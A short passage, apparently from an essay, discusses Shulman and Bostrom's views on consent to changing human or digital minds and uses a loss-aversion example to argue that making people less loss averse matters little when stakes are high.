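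Shulman and Bostrom note that altering humans is likely to be harder than designing a new mind, and that radical changes could destroy parts of human nature we value. Bostrom and Shulman want stronger standards of consent for changes to any mind, human or digital. Consent to a pill that removes loss aversion would mean little if people were going to lose their houses whether or not they took it.

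Making people less loss averse would also achieve little where the stakes are highest. Reducing a human's λ from 2 to 1 turns a harmful transfer into a beneficial one when g is 1.5, but only raises the benefit from 998 to 999 when g is 1,000.
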